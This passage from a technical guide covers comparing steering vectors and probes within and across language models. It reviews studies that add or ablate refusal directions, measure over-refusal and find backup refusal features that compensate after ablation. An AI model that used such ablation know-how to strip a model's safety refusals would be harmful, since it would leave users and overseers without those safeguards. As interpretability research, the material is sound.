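The random vectors show how much adding any vector of that length changes the outcome. The mean-difference vector for an unrelated concept is a stricter control, because it lies in the directions along which activations vary, while most of a random vector lies outside them.

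Comparing two steering vectors takes more than one dose, because very small doses have no effect and very large ones break the model, so different vectors can look the same at either extreme. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) extends its range until the one or two largest doses on each side produce incoherent text or broken images, which ensures that the useful doses lie in between. Measuring each vector's effects and side effects across the range also makes it possible to compare vectors at the same level of side effects instead of the same dose.

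Swapping a steering vector also involves choosing its length. *Steering Awareness* (2025) normally leaves each mean difference at its natural length, but rescales all vectors to one length when it compares extraction methods. It makes sense to keep the natural length when using a published vector as it stands, and to rescale when testing whether the directions agree.

### How small a difference counts

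Before running the test, researchers should set the equivalence margin, which is the largest difference in effect that would not matter for the intended use. The vectors count as equivalent if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests, each at the 5 per cent level.

Suppose the chat vector raises the formality of chat replies by 1 point, and a difference of up to 0.2 points is acceptable. The e-mail vector raises formality by 0.9 points, and the difference between the two vectors' effects varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1 point.

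| Prompts | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.10 to 0.30 | −0.06 to 0.26 | No | Not shown |
| 400 | 0.002 to 0.198 | 0.02 to 0.18 | Yes | Yes |

With 100 prompts the difference is not significant, but often that only means the test was small. The difference could still be as large as 0.26, so we cannot conclude that the vectors are equivalent. With 400 prompts the difference is significant, but the vectors are equivalent for this purpose.

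The margin should be a fraction of the effect of B's own vector, such as the 20 per cent in this example, because two vectors with no effect would also pass under a fixed margin.

Small test sets can establish equivalence only within wide margins. If two vectors each make the model refuse 95 of 100 prompts, and the two sets of prompts are independent, the 90 per cent interval for the difference in refusal rates runs from −5 to +5 percentage points. These results cannot establish equivalence within a margin narrower than 5 points, even though the observed rates are identical.

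### Eleven refusal directions

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 categories of requests that a model may decline. Six categories cover safety or policy, two cover requests for things the model cannot do, two cover requests that are too incomplete or indeterminate to answer, and one covers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each direction is a mean difference computed from 32 prompts of each kind.

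In Gemma-2-9B-IT, cosines between the directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.956 to 0.990, so estimation noise does not explain the low values. According to the paper, differences in topic might explain some of them.

The paper then added each direction while the model answered the same 200 prompts, half of which it should refuse. At a dose of 100, Gemma refused 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of the benign ones, whichever direction was added. This agreement alone is weak evidence, because differences between directions can't show when the model refuses almost everything. At a dose of 30, refusal of benign prompts (over-refusal) ranged from 38 to 82 per cent depending on the direction.

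Comparing directions at equal over-refusal gives better evidence. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person reached 66 per cent over-refusal at a dose of 60, and the direction from requests for help with crimes reached it at 30. At those doses, the model refused 100 and 98 per cent of harmful prompts, respectively. The two directions therefore give nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and over-refusing, but at different doses.

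The cosines largely account for the difference in dose. If only the component along the crime direction affects refusal, we can predict each direction's over-refusal by interpolating in the crime direction's dose curve. The next table shows these predictions for the four non-safety categories at a dose of 60.

| Category | Cosine with the crime direction | Component at dose 60 | Predicted over-refusal | Measured over-refusal |
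|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 0.41 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Incomplete | 0.40 | 24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Indeterminate | 0.57 | 34 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Unsupported | 0.48 | 29 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

For the other six categories, the prediction is too low by 0.04 to 0.17, so the crime direction is probably not exactly the shared component. Still, a cosine of 0.4 is consistent with a common effect at 0.4 times the strength, and the rest of the vector may have a different effect.

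The paper's explanation uses sparse autoencoders, networks that decompose an activation into many rarely active features. For each of 11 categories, the paper ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they fired on refused prompts than on answered ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 features were common to all categories. This overlap may be inflated because features that never fire tie at a difference of zero. If fewer than 1,000 features have a positive difference, the same tied features could fill the rest of every list.

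The shared trade-off does not hold for all 11 directions in every model. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the direction from incomplete requests left refusal at 50 per cent and over-refusal at 47 per cent, about the same as without steering. By construction, the unsteered model refuses half of the benign prompts, yet Gemma's over-refusal at a dose of 10 was only 20 to 29 per cent. Adding a refusal direction should not halve over-refusal, so the baseline and the dose curves may come from different runs. Comparisons between directions at different doses do not depend on that baseline.

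#### Three tests of one pair

Refusal rates don't measure how the model refuses, so a language-model judge sorted the steered refusals by the reason given, using 25 prompts per direction. The next table shows these results alongside those from addition and ablation for the two directions in Gemma that had matching trade-offs. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.41.

| Test | Person direction | Crime direction |
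|---|---|---|
| Addition: refusal at 66% over-refusal | 100% | 98% |
| Style: most common reason given | Limits of the model (100%) | Safety or ethics (88%) |
| Ablation: share of refusals removed | 0.4% | 14.1% |

The two directions are nearly interchangeable for raising the refusal rate, but they produce clearly different wording. For ablation, they count as equivalent with a margin of 20 percentage points but not with one of 10, because the 90 per cent interval for the difference is about 10 to 18 points. The difference in style was smaller in the other two models, where the person direction also led mostly to safety-based refusals.

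In a separate test, the paper ablated one direction derived from safety prompts and measured how often the models still refused. Gemma still refused 34 to 45 per cent of requests in the four non-safety categories and at most 15 per cent in the others. The split was less clear in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which refused 43 per cent of requests in one of the safety categories and only 11 per cent of incomplete requests. Each figure is based on 47 prompts that Gemma had refused before ablation. The paper did not check whether the other models also refused these prompts without ablation.

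Adding a direction to a model's activations tests whether it is enough to produce refusal, while ablating it tests whether the model depends on the component its activations already have along that direction. Many directions can produce refusal when added even if the model normally relies on few of them, so two vectors with similar effects under addition may well differ under ablation.

### Compensation after an ablation

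A weak ablation effect does not prove that the model doesn't use a direction, because later layers may compensate for the ablation. Suppose a model's output is h₁ + h₂, and a later block adds max(0, 4 − h₁) to h₂. For the activation (4, 0), the block adds nothing and the output is 4. If we ablate the first coordinate, the block adds 4 to the second, so the output is still 4. Ablating only the second coordinate also leaves the output at 4. Ablating both at every layer reduces the output to 0, so the output depends entirely on the pair even though ablating either direction alone has no effect.

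*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work by Prakash and colleagues, who found backup refusal features that stay dormant until an intervention suppresses earlier ones. Ablating a direction at every layer does not prevent these backups from activating, because they can write along a different direction.

One can measure compensation by running the ablation twice, once normally and once with the outputs of all later blocks fixed at their values from the unablated run. The second run gives the direct effect of losing the component. If the effect is much smaller in the first run, later blocks have compensated. A comparison of two directions by ablation should also include their direct effects, because the same later blocks could compensate for both and hide a real difference between them.

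### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

If u and v are orthogonal, ablating v from an activation leaves its score along u unchanged at that point. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested whether the score also stays unchanged in later layers. They used gradient descent to find a refusal direction orthogonal to the mean-difference direction. They then ablated each direction separately on 128 harmful instructions and measured the cosine between the last token's activation and the other direction at each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction reduced the cosine with the other in later layers.

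A single connection is enough to cause this, even between orthogonal axes. If a block adds 0.5h₁ to h₂, the activation (4, 2) becomes (4, 4). Ablating the first coordinate before the block leaves the second at 2, half its normal value.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions u and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

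cos(h_l, u) = cos(h_l without v, u) and cos(h_l, v) = cos(h_l without u, v)

Here "h_l without v" is the activation at layer l when v is ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. The definition covers both kinds of interaction, loss of expression (as in the last example) and compensation.

Orthogonal directions can fail this criterion even when no block connects them. For h = (3, 4), the cosine with the second axis is 0.8. Ablating the first axis leaves (0, 4), and the cosine rises to 1 because the activation is shorter. This is a real change in a model with RMSNorm, because the next block receives the normalised activation. The dot product is the better measure for detecting only what the blocks themselves add to the activation.

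Wollschläger and colleagues penalised changes in these cosines during training and found refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B that barely affected one another's expression. Ablating several of these directions together changed behaviour more than ablating one, whereas ablating mean differences from several layers together brought no improvement. They take this as evidence of separate mechanisms, but note that optimising all the directions on the same target responses may limit how distinct the mechanisms can be.

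Two independent directions may have the same effect when added, which would make them interchangeable as steering vectors. Wollschläger and colleagues also found "concept cones", sets containing every non-negative combination of a few orthogonal vectors. The directions they sampled from these cones generally influenced refusal. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective as the dimension grew.

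### Function vectors across input formats

Vectors for the same concept can be almost perpendicular when they come from prompts in different formats. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and causes, in four Llama and Qwen models. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation and left the last answer blank. The prompts came in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice.

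They used these prompts to build two kinds of vector, each the sum of a few attention heads' outputs. For function vectors, they selected the heads whose outputs most improved the answer when copied into a prompt with scrambled examples. For concept vectors, they selected the heads whose outputs were most similar for the same relation across formats. The top ten heads from each selection had at most one head in common in any model.

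Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so the similarity mostly reflected the format. The corresponding average for concept vectors was 0.55, and these vectors grouped mainly by relation.

The steering test used prompts that mixed English examples of one relation with translations into French. For a prompt ending in "salty", the unsteered model gave a 49 per cent probability to the start of the French translation and 2 per cent to "sweet". The table shows the largest gains in probability, in percentage points, from adding antonym vectors.

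| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet", so the French function vector conveyed the relation together with a language. The vector would still fail a test that tracks only the probability of a single target word, here "sweet". The multiple-choice function vector mostly conveyed the layout of the prompt.

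Concept vectors were more consistent across formats than function vectors in all four models, but function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched. Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose one steering strength per model, and did not compare the vectors at strengths that produced equal side effects. Concept vectors also had little effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation already present in the prompt, so in a context without one, a vector swapped in from another context would fail, and so would the context's own vector.

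Head outputs could have a causal effect across formats even when the cosines between formats were low. When Opiełka and colleagues copied the outputs of single heads from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open-ended English ones, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. From French to English, the increase was 0.41. Copying into multiple-choice prompts had far less effect, with increases of 0.02 from English and 0.01 from French. Without the corresponding figures for copying within a format, it is unclear whether multiple-choice prompts are hard to influence with these heads in particular or with any single head.

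### Vectors from different prompt types

Steering vectors can have similar average effects but different effects on individual prompts. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat toward 36 behaviours with vectors derived from seven types of training prompt. Some prompts included an instruction or five worked examples, and some already contained the answer token. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

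No prompt type was systematically better than the others. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one vector were also easy to steer with the rest, and for many pairs of prompt types the correlation across behaviours was above 0.8. The correlations across individual test prompts were much more mixed. The vector from prompts with five examples correlated negatively with many of the others, so it tended to help on prompts where those vectors did not.

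These disagreements matter because steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the test prompts, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent between behaviours. Two vectors could both raise the average by 1 if one added 2 to only the first half of the prompts and the other added 2 to only the second half. Swapping them would leave the average the same but change the result for every prompt.

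Random sampling cannot explain the low correlations, because Braun measured logit differences, which are fixed for a given prompt and vector. Estimation error in the vectors could contribute. A swap test should therefore report how strongly the two vectors' effects correlate across prompts and, as a reference, the same correlation for two vectors computed from separate halves of the same training data.

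Part of the geometric difference comes from the token position. If the training prompt already contains the answer, the activation comes from a token where the model predicts what follows the answer. Otherwise, it comes from the token where the model predicts the answer itself. Braun suggests that these two tasks need different representations, which would make the mean differences point in different directions even for the same behaviour.

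### From one token position to another

In a position swap, one chooses which token to extract the steering vector from and which tokens to add it to. To separate the effects of these choices, one can extract a vector from each of two positions and test each vector at both, which gives four combinations. If both vectors work at one position and neither works at the other, the difference is due to where they are added.

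The usable steering strength varies widely with the target position. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) steered a Gemma and a Llama model with mean-difference vectors at four sets of positions. The table shows the largest multiples of the vector that the paper used.

| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
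| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The dose limit was 17 to 27 times as high when the vector was added only to the last prompt token as when it was added to all tokens. Adding it to every output token allowed the same dose as adding it to the last prompt token alone, so the number of steered tokens does not explain the difference. Most of the sensitivity seems to come from the earlier prompt tokens. A factor of 3 would be near the maximum in one setting and might have no visible effect in another, so each position needs its own dose curve.

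Some token positions stop mattering partway through the model, and a steering vector added there after that point would fail whatever its direction. *Line of Sight* (2025) added steering vectors at the image tokens of a model that reads images and text. Vectors of the same size had less effect at deeper layers. Zeroing the activations at all image tokens was catastrophic in early layers but had a negligible effect on the output's coherence after layer 12, apparently because the model had already moved the information elsewhere.

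### From one layer to another

Raw doses are not comparable between layers because the activations differ in length. Suppose a typical activation has length 20 at layer 10 and length 60 at layer 25. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns the first by 27 degrees and the second by only 9. Normalisation removes the length, so the block at layer 25 receives a much smaller change. Scaling each dose to the length of the activation corrects for this, but a vector added at an earlier layer also passes through more blocks, which can amplify or cancel it. Equal relative doses can therefore still differ in effect, so the final comparison should again use doses that produce equal side effects.

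A vector may also lose its effect away from the best layer for steering because no vector would work well there. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tried every layer of two models and found that the best layer was very consistent across datasets: layer 13 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

There are two ways to move a steering vector v from layer 10 to layer 20. One is to add v at layer 20. The other is to add v at layer 10, record how the activations at layer 20 change, and add that change at layer 20 instead. The change equals v plus the resulting differences in the outputs of the blocks in between. If one adds the exact change for each prompt at every token position, the computation after layer 20 is the same as when steering at layer 10, by construction. The first method tests whether v has the same effect at both layers, and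 the effects can differ even if the model represents the concept in the same way throughout.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined vectors trained separately at each layer to improve reasoning. The change that an early vector caused at a later layer was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained at that later layer, but the trained vectors had similar effects on the model. For all layers except the last, the effects of any two vectors had a cosine of at least 0.75, with one cluster for layers 0 to 17 and another for layers 18 to 26. The effect of the last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

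The paper concludes that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. In this model, a vector from another layer could produce a similar effect. New vectors trained at layers 14 and 15, and constrained to be orthogonal to the originals, performed worse than the originals. In the Qwen1.5 coding experiment, by contrast, hundreds of orthogonal vectors at one layer produced the same behaviour, though at nearly three times the original vector's length.

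## Carrying probes and steering vectors to another model

A meaningful cosine between concept directions from two different models requires a map from one model's activations to the other's. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so the dot product of a vector from each is undefined. Models of equal width would still need a map, because the third coordinate in one has no particular relation to the third coordinate in the other. The cosine also depends on which map is used, so it is more informative to carry a direction over and test whether it detects or steers the concept in the second model.

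### Two transfer rules

Suppose we run the same texts through models A and B and fit an affine map, which is a matrix plus an offset, in each direction:

h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b_AB

h_A ≈ M_BA h_B + b_BA

A steering vector is a displacement. Adding δ to A's activation changes the predicted activation in B by

M_AB(h_A + δ) + b_AB − (M_AB h_A + b_AB) = M_AB δ

The offset cancels, so a steering vector goes forward through the matrix alone.

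A probe turns an activation into a score. To apply A's probe to an activation from B, we first map the activation back to A:

w·h_A ≈ w·(M_BA h_B + b_BA) = (M_BAᵀw)·h_B + constant

The constant does not affect the ranking, so the probe's weights in B are M_BAᵀw. Moving a probe from A to B therefore requires the transpose of the map from B to A. If the two matrices were inverses, these would be the formulas for changing coordinates within one model. No exact inverse exists between models of different widths, so researchers have to fit the second map as well.

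The two rules can give very different vectors. Suppose B's activations are the same as A's except that the second coordinate is ten times as large. M_AB multiplies the second coordinate by 10, and M_BA divides it by 10. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10) in B. The probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1), which gives every text the same score in B as the original probe gave it in A. The cosine between the two new vectors is only 0.20, although both started as (1, 1).

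Using the wrong rule can ruin a good probe. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the best probe was (1, −0.9), with an AUROC of 0.95. The probe rule turns it into (1, −0.09) and keeps that AUROC. The steering rule turns it into (1, −9), which is equivalent to (1, −90) in A's coordinates. The resulting score is almost entirely noise, with an AUROC of 0.50. Applying the probe rule to the steering vector (1, 1) would give (1, 0.1), which moves the second coordinate by a hundredth of the right amount.

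Under a pure rotation Q, the map from A to B is Q and the map back is Qᵀ. The transpose of Qᵀ is Q, so both rules give the same vector. Adding uniform scaling would change only the vectors' lengths.

### Transfer between models of one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes from the same family. They trained two maps together on web text, one in each direction, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other.

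On eight binary classification datasets, probes trained on Pythia-70m and moved to Pythia-160m without retraining were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160m.

The steering experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with vectors that make the model answer English prompts in another language. Each vector was the mean difference between text in that language and English text. Success was the share of 163 responses that were in the target language. The baselines were no steering and steering with the model's own vector. The table shows some results for the 2B model, which almost never used these languages without steering.

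| Language | 2B's own vector | Vector carried from 9B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
| French | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

An average over languages would hide this split. Transfer generally worked better for languages that were more common in the web text. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on that same text, which may have contained too little Hungarian and Latvian for a good fit. But the two models may also represent rare languages differently. Refitting the maps on multilingual text would help distinguish these explanations.

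In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used the same pair of Gemma models. They proposed that models with the same tokenizer and training data express a common set of features, so an affine map should connect their activations. They fitted maps from the smaller model to the larger one on ten million tokens and used them to transfer mean-difference steering vectors. In a small test of refusal, the transferred vectors had about the same effect as the larger model's own.

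Their larger test used multiple-choice questions and measured how much the steered 9B model preferred one answer over the other, as a difference in logits. For most tasks, the logit differences under the carried vector correlated strongly with those under the model's own vector, and the mean squared error was low. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the logit differences include the model's preference before steering. If neither vector had any effect, the correlation would be 1 and the error 0. Correlating the changes each vector causes in the logit difference would avoid this problem.

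Bello and colleagues' formula for carrying a steering vector also adds the map's offset, which should be left out because a steering vector is a displacement. Suppose the matrix turns a steering vector into (1, 0) and the offset is (0, 3). The formula gives (1, 3), which has a cosine of 0.32 with the correct vector, (1, 0). The opposite steering vector becomes (−1, 3), so two vectors that should point in opposite directions have a cosine of 0.8. The offset may have been too short to matter much in their experiments, but anyone reusing the method should omit it.

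Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues moved steering vectors between model sizes and across model families in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). Bello and colleagues report that this study mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, got mixed or negative results with affine maps, and trained the map on the same data that produced the steering vectors. A flexible map trained that way could learn to match the two models on the steered concept alone, so a successful transfer would be weaker evidence that the models share a representation more generally.

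### Probes and steering vectors across three families

These studies either transferred probes between some pairs of models and steering vectors between others, or transferred only one of the two. Sadeghi and Becker transferred both between the same pairs, using their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and the truthfulness and sentiment directions described earlier. Three models give six ordered pairs, or twelve combinations with two concepts.

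Each map is a ridge regression fitted on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, with no concept labels. Each probe result is the carried probe's AUROC above chance divided by that of the target's own probe. Each steering result is the effect of the carried mean difference divided by the effect of the target's own mean difference, at the target's side-effect budget.

| Source and target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
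|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target's above-chance AUROC, while the mean differences reached 44 to 93 per cent of the target's steering effect. The steering ratio was lower than the probing ratio in 11 of the 12 combinations. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had defined strong sharing as a ratio of at least 0.8 and weak sharing as a ratio below 0.5. By these criteria, nine combinations are inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio falls between the two thresholds. Two count as shared for both probing and steering, and one (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma) counts as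 shared for probing only.

The gap between probing and steering is probably smaller than the table implies. The target probes' AUROCs were near the ceiling, which inflates the share that the carried probes retained. Measured by d′ separation, the carried probes retained only 65 to 79 per cent. The steering share was then lower than the probing share in 9 of the 12 combinations, including all six for truthfulness, compared with 11 when using AUROC. The twelve results are also not independent, because each model appears in four of the six pairs.

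The comparison also depends on which steering vector is carried over. For sentiment, the direction at λ = 10τ, which lies between the best probe and the mean difference, steered the target better than the carried mean difference in all six pairs. Its effect was 0.79 to 1.20 times that of the target's own mean difference. For truthfulness, it was better in only two of the six pairs. So when a carried mean difference steers poorly, another steering vector from the same source may steer better.

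#### The wrong rule and the rotation

Sadeghi and Becker also applied each rule to the wrong kind of vector. When they used the steering rule to carry probes into Gemma, the retained shares were only 0.10, 0.10, −0.10 and 0.17. The shares were higher, from 0.62 to 0.87, when they used it to carry probes out of Gemma or between the other models. Steering with vectors carried by the probe rule was worse in all twelve combinations.

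The rules preserve different properties, as Gemma's mean difference shows most clearly. This vector steers Gemma but barely separates the classes. Carried to Llama and Qwen with the probe rule, it also separated the classes poorly in those models (AUROC 0.52 to 0.58) and had almost no steering effect. Carried with the steering rule, it steered them 62 to 81 per cent as strongly as their own mean differences.

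As another control, they replaced the regression maps with an orthogonal Procrustes map, the best-fitting rotation (possibly with a reflection). For probes, this map did about as well as the regression maps in 10 of 12 combinations. The exceptions were the two sentiment pairs into Gemma, where the retained shares were 0.57 and 0.76, compared with 0.86 and 0.91 for the regression maps. They did not test the Procrustes map for steering.

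#### Effective steering at a cosine below zero

Once a vector has been carried over, its cosine with the target's own vector can be computed. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the carried mean difference had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.81 with the target's own. The usual baseline for random vectors is far too low for judging these values. When Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the source's labels before computing the mean difference, the 95th percentile of the resulting cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 across combinations. Cosines can be this high because the activations vary mainly along a few directions. If the map matches those directions, even meaningless mean differences can be similar.

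The two sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02, no higher than with shuffled labels. Yet they steered Gemma 0.72 and 0.70 times as strongly as its own mean-difference vector, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the cosines that nothing had transferred.

The likely reason is that Gemma's own mean difference has a large component, noted earlier, that helps with neither detection nor steering. The cosine between the carried direction and Gemma's own was negative only for the mean difference itself. It was positive for members of the family closer to the probe, reaching 0.50 for directions carried from Llama and 0.64 for those from Qwen.

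### Moving vectors with a rotation

If two models' activations differ mostly by a rotation, one rule is enough to transfer probes and steering vectors between them. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this with vectors for individual words. They got these vectors from the Jacobian lens, which gives each word the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce it, to first order and averaged over many contexts.

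For 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 language models in five families, they fitted a rotation on the vectors of 6,000 words. They then used it to carry over the vectors of 300 other words, which shared no stem with the first set, and steered the receiving model with them. They measured success by the pattern of changes across 2,499 other words, not by the probability of the target word. Steering toward "dog", for instance, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The table gives the rank correlation between the patterns produced by the carried vector and by the receiver's own vector.

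| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Unrestricted linear map (ridge regression) | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0.00 or below | 0.00 or below |

The rotation's correlation was 92 per cent of the unrestricted map's. But a rank correlation measures the pattern of an effect, not its size, so these results cannot be compared directly with Sadeghi and Becker's steering shares. A vector carried to another model could produce the right pattern at half the strength. Maps between language models did not need to be fitted on sensitivities either, since maps fitted on ordinary activations gave correlations of 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for ridge regression.

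Murphy and Brostow's vectors are gradients, so they transform like probe weights under a change of coordinates, even though the experiment adds them to activations like steering vectors. Under a rotation, probe weights and steering vectors transform the same way. The unrestricted map also works here because Murphy and Brostow fitted it on the gradients themselves. It would be the wrong map for a mean difference if the models' coordinates differ by a stretch that is larger in some directions than in others.

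Such a stretch accounted for most of what the rotation missed. When Murphy and Brostow rescaled the axes using each model's own covariance and then fitted a rotation, the correlations rose to 0.84 in the middle layers and 0.77 in the late ones, nearly matching the unrestricted map. The stretch may matter more for some models than for others. Agreement with other families was somewhat lower for Gemma-3's word vectors than for the other models', and Gemma was also the model on which Sadeghi and Becker's steering rule failed for probes.

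It remains unclear why independently trained models differ mainly by a rotation. Normalisation largely fixes the angles within each model, as described earlier, but does not make the angles in one model match those in another. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models trained on the same world learn the same relations among concepts, but they do not test this.

Rotated vectors also had an effect beyond language models, though sometimes a much weaker one. In Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, adding a rotated "elephant minus dog" vector or a similar one to half of an image meant that the model's output included the new object in that half in 92 per cent of tests, compared with 100 per cent for the model's own vectors. In image classifiers trained without any text, rotated word vectors had 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own vectors, and the unrestricted map raised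 this to 27 per cent. About two-thirds of the increase went equally to related classes, so the vectors mostly carried a broad category.

Other evidence that models match up to a rotation is purely geometric. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduced each model's activations to the same number of dimensions, gave every dimension equal variance and fitted one rotation per pair of models. Displacements from one concept to another then had an average cosine of 0.91 between language models, while the concepts' positions had a cosine of only 0.36. The positions include each model's average activation, which cancels in a displacement, so the result fits the rule of carrying steering vectors without the offset. But 0.91 is a plain cosine and doesn't estimate how well these displacements would steer.

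### What a loss in transfer can mean

A carried steering vector may be weak because the map is poor or because the two models use the concept differently. The map's overall fit is only a rough guide to which explanation is right. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance on held-out neutral text but only 13 to 47 per cent on the concept texts, so they decline to classify any pair as sharing neither use. Yet differences in fit do not explain the differences in steering between pairs. For truthfulness, the two pairs with Gemma as the target had the best fit on concept texts and the lowest steering shares. The fit is measured over all the variance in the activations, most of which may be unrelated to truthfulness.

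Regression alone can weaken a carried vector, even if the concept has the same effect on both models. Suppose both models have two coordinates with variance 1, and formality shifts each coordinate by 1. On neutral text, the first coordinates of the two models have a correlation of 0.9 and the second coordinates only 0.3. The regression map multiplies the coordinates by these correlations, so the vector (1, 1) becomes (0.9, 0.3). If the later layers of B respond only to the second coordinate, the carried vector has 45 per cent of the effect of B's own vector when both are scaled to the same length.

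This problem affects a probe less because the map only has to preserve one score, and errors that don't change that score don't matter. A steering vector needs the right component along every direction that the later layers respond to. Probes may transfer better partly because they are easier to map, rather than because the models are more similar in how they read a concept.

To locate the loss, one can split the target's own mean difference. If both models read the same labelled texts, then

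Δμ_B = M_AB Δμ_A + Δe

where Δe is the difference between the classes' average prediction errors. This holds exactly for any affine map. In the example, Δe is (0.1, 0.7), and it accounts for 70 per cent of the effect on the second coordinate. Steering B with the two parts separately, at the lengths they have in the equation, shows how much of the effect the map failed to carry.

The next step is to try to improve the map. Refitting it on unlabelled texts that contain the concept may help only modestly. In the example, adding equal numbers of formal and informal texts raises the second multiplier only from 0.3 to 0.44. Bello and colleagues suggest predicting the target layer from all of the source's layers at once, which would help if the concept appears at a different depth in the source. If Δe keeps its steering effect under every map one tries, the source model probably does not represent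 that part of the concept in a form the maps can use.

Sampling noise can also leave a remainder, just as it lowered the cosines between Scherbakov and colleagues' small-sample vectors. A second vector, estimated in the target model from separate texts, shows how much of the target model's own steering effect can be reproduced without a map. If a carried vector does as well as this second vector, the transfer has caused no measurable loss.

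Sometimes the concept itself differs between the models. Sadeghi and Becker labelled questions for their "unknown" direction using each model's own answers, and agreement between models on which questions they could not answer was only moderate (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56 to 0.65). Even a perfect map would therefore carry the source's version of "unknown", which covers a partly different set of questions from the target's. The carried probes still kept 89 to 96 per cent of the above-chance AUROC, but the carried mean differences produced only 30 to 79 per cent of the increase in abstention on uncertain errors that the target's own mean difference produced.

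## Comparing directions by what they do downstream

Two steering vectors have the same effect at a given point in a text if they change the model's next-token probabilities in the same way. Measuring this doesn't require grading generated text. The methods differ in how much of the later computation they include. The method that needs the least compute leaves out the later layers, two others replace them with a linear approximation, and the most accurate runs the full model with each vector added at the strength used for steering.

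### Projection through the unembedding matrix

A vector v added to the residual stream stays there unless a later block cancels it. If the later blocks also produced the same outputs as before, the final activation would change by exactly v, and the logit of token t would change by about

Δz_t = (u_t·v) / σ

Here u_t is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, multiplied by the learned gains of the final normalisation, and σ is the scale by which that normalisation divides. Researchers call this projection the logit lens. It needs no prompts, because σ rescales all the changes equally and so does not affect their relative sizes. In Llama-3.1-8B it takes about half a billion multiplications per vector, roughly a fifteenth of the computation needed to process one token.

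The projection fails when later blocks respond to v. Suppose the logit of "Sincerely" equals the second coordinate of the final activation, and a later block adds 3h₁ to h₂. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 3) before that block raises the logit by 3. The projection gives 0 for the first vector and 3 for the second, so it misses the first vector's effect.

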